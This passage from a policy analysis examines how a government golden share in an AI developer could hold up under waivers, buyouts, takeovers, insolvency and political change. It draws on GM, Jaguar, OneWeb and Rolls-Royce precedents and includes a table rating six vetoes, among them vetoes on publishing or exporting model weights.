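The government could also start again by financing the buyer and writing new terms into the buyer's charter, as it did at GM in 2009. If the old company reorganises instead of selling its business, the Bankruptcy Code requires its new charter to prohibit non-voting shares. A new golden share should therefore have at least one ordinary vote, so that nobody can argue the law forbids it.

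### A later government

A golden share lets its holder decide whether to consent to certain changes, and a new holder may decide differently. At Jaguar, the minister agreed to lift the cap on shareholdings fourteen months before it was due to expire. The charter protects the government against the company's other owners, but it does not protect the public if the government consents to everything they propose.

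OneWeb's share has lasted through four prime ministers and a change of governing party. After a reorganisation in 2023, an order transferred it from the business secretary to the new science secretary. A charter that names one department should say who takes over if that department is abolished.

The consequences of a waiver depend on the asset. If a careless Secretary lets a developer sell one data centre, the next Secretary can still refuse to let it sell another, but nobody can withdraw a powerful model's weights once they have been published with the Secretary's consent. For irreversible decisions like this, the authorising law should require the Secretary to notify Congress and wait, perhaps for 30 days, before the consent takes effect. Congress could use the time to hold a hearing or pass a law. It could not give one of its committees the power to overrule the Secretary, because the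 Supreme Court struck down such arrangements in 1983.

A government can also abandon a right by not monitoring compliance with it. Officials who stop reading a developer's reports may learn of a forbidden transfer years later. The charter should state that consent to one transaction does not cover the next, and that silence does not waive a right unless the clause says so. Even with those terms, the government still needs staff who understand the company.

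### What a healthy firm can offer

A developer that has recovered can pay the government to cancel a veto. Suppose the veto over data centres raises the developer's borrowing costs by $250 million a year and has eight years left. At a discount rate of 10%, those extra costs are worth about $1.33 billion today, so the developer would gain by paying the Treasury $1 billion to cancel the veto. The minister could announce the $1 billion immediately, while any harm from a later sale would probably fall on a successor.

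A deal to end the veto early benefits both sides if the state no longer needs the data centres. To make abuse harder, the law could require an independent estimate of what the public would lose, and the payment should not go to the department that agrees to the deal. Vetoes over model weights should not be for sale, because there is no reliable way to price the harm from a stolen or misused model.

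A company can also argue that the share drives away customers. Space Intel Report wrote that Eutelsat had left Britain's golden share "fully intact", which made the network harder to sell to the European Union. Connectivity Business News reported that when the companies announced the merger, a spokesperson told the press that the European Commission checks the security of anyone bidding for its satellite contracts. The golden share may have made the negotiations harder, but a group that included Eutelsat still won the EU's contract for a secure satellite network in December 2024.

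An AI developer could make the same complaint with more force. A foreign hospital or defence ministry may not want to depend on a model whose future versions need Washington's approval. The government could reassure these customers by promising that the veto will never interrupt a service they already use.

A developer could also escape the government's control gradually by moving its work abroad. If its charter required it to keep its headquarters and 2,000 staff in California, it could comply and still hire its next 3,000 researchers in Toronto. OneWeb's terms make this harder by covering the centre of operations as well as the headquarters. They also require the company to move intellectual property registered overseas to its British subsidiaries, unless that would do it significant harm. For an AI developer, a rule about where the training code and weights are kept would be more useful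 than one about its head office.

### Six rights and six events

The table assumes that the golden share is a separate class of stock, has the merger protections above, and is based on a law that lets it continue after repayment. It also assumes that Congress has not passed a special bankruptcy rule. Entries marked J are judgements, because no known case involves a closely similar right in a similar event. The other entries are based on precedent.

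| Right | State sells its ordinary shares | New share issues | Merger or takeover | Insolvency | New government | Pressure from the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto on every release | Weakens (J) | Holds | Partly holds (J) | Fails (J) | Weakens (J) | Weakens (J) |
| Veto on publishing certain weights | Probably holds (J) | Holds | Partly holds (J) | Fails (J) | Uncertain (J) | Probably holds (J) |
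| Veto on transferring weights abroad | Probably holds (J) | Holds | Mostly holds (J) | Fails (J) | Uncertain (J) | Weakens (J) |
| Veto on selling computing sites | Holds | Holds | Probably holds (J) | Fails (J) | Holds | Weakens (J) |
| Headquarters veto | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails (J) | Holds | Holds in name (J) |
| Passive stake | Ends | Shrinks | Turns into cash or other shares | Usually worthless | Can be sold | Can be bought back |

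All five vetoes survive new share issues, as OneWeb's did. All five would probably fail in a bankruptcy sale, because they restrict the old company and not the buyer. A foreign buyer might still face investment screening or export controls, but the government has those powers without a golden share.

Repayment strengthens the developer's free-speech argument against a veto on every release, and a veto that broad is the easiest kind to attack. After a takeover, the veto would not reach models that the buyer developed separately. The veto also forces ministers to decide every few weeks, so a new government that dislikes regulation could approve every release as it came up. Each delay costs the firm revenue, which gives it a constant reason to lobby.

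The **veto on publishing certain weights** is easier to defend in court after repayment than the general veto, because its scope is narrow and it states the dangers it is meant to prevent. A takeover would leave the same gap in both. The entry for a new government is uncertain because ministers would rarely need to use the veto, but one bad consent could not be undone. A firm that sells access to its models may tolerate the restriction for years, since it has little to gain by giving its best weights away. A developer whose business depends on open models would fight it much harder.

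**Veto on transferring weights abroad.** The security reason for this veto still applies after the state sells its shares. The veto should also survive a takeover reasonably well, because sending a copy to a foreign parent would need consent. The parent's staff could still use the model remotely unless the charter restricted that too. As the firm grows, it will want to run its models in data centres near its foreign customers. The government will probably approve sites in friendly countries, and each extra copy will increase the risk of theft.

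**Veto on selling computing sites.** The government's veto over large disposals by Rolls-Royce is the closest precedent. It has survived the sale of the government's shares and several changes of ruling party. It also survived the creation of a new parent company, but that was an internal reorganisation, so the entry for takeovers is still a judgement. Lenders would press for changes because the veto makes their collateral less valuable, and a minister could relax it for one site without much risk.

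**Headquarters veto.** This is probably the most durable veto in the table because it restricts a healthy firm so little. A company can obey it for decades while most of its research moves elsewhere. The veto over OneWeb's headquarters survived both a merger and a change of ruling party. Such a right does not require the government to own any ordinary shares, as the US Steel veto shows.

A passive stake can be sold, bought back, wiped out or diluted, and GM provides precedents for the first three. The Treasury's influence ended when it sold its shares, including 200 million that GM bought back. The old company's shareholders had been left with nothing in 2009. Britain's stake in OneWeb shrank with each share issue that Britain did not join, and became a smaller percentage of Eutelsat after the merger.
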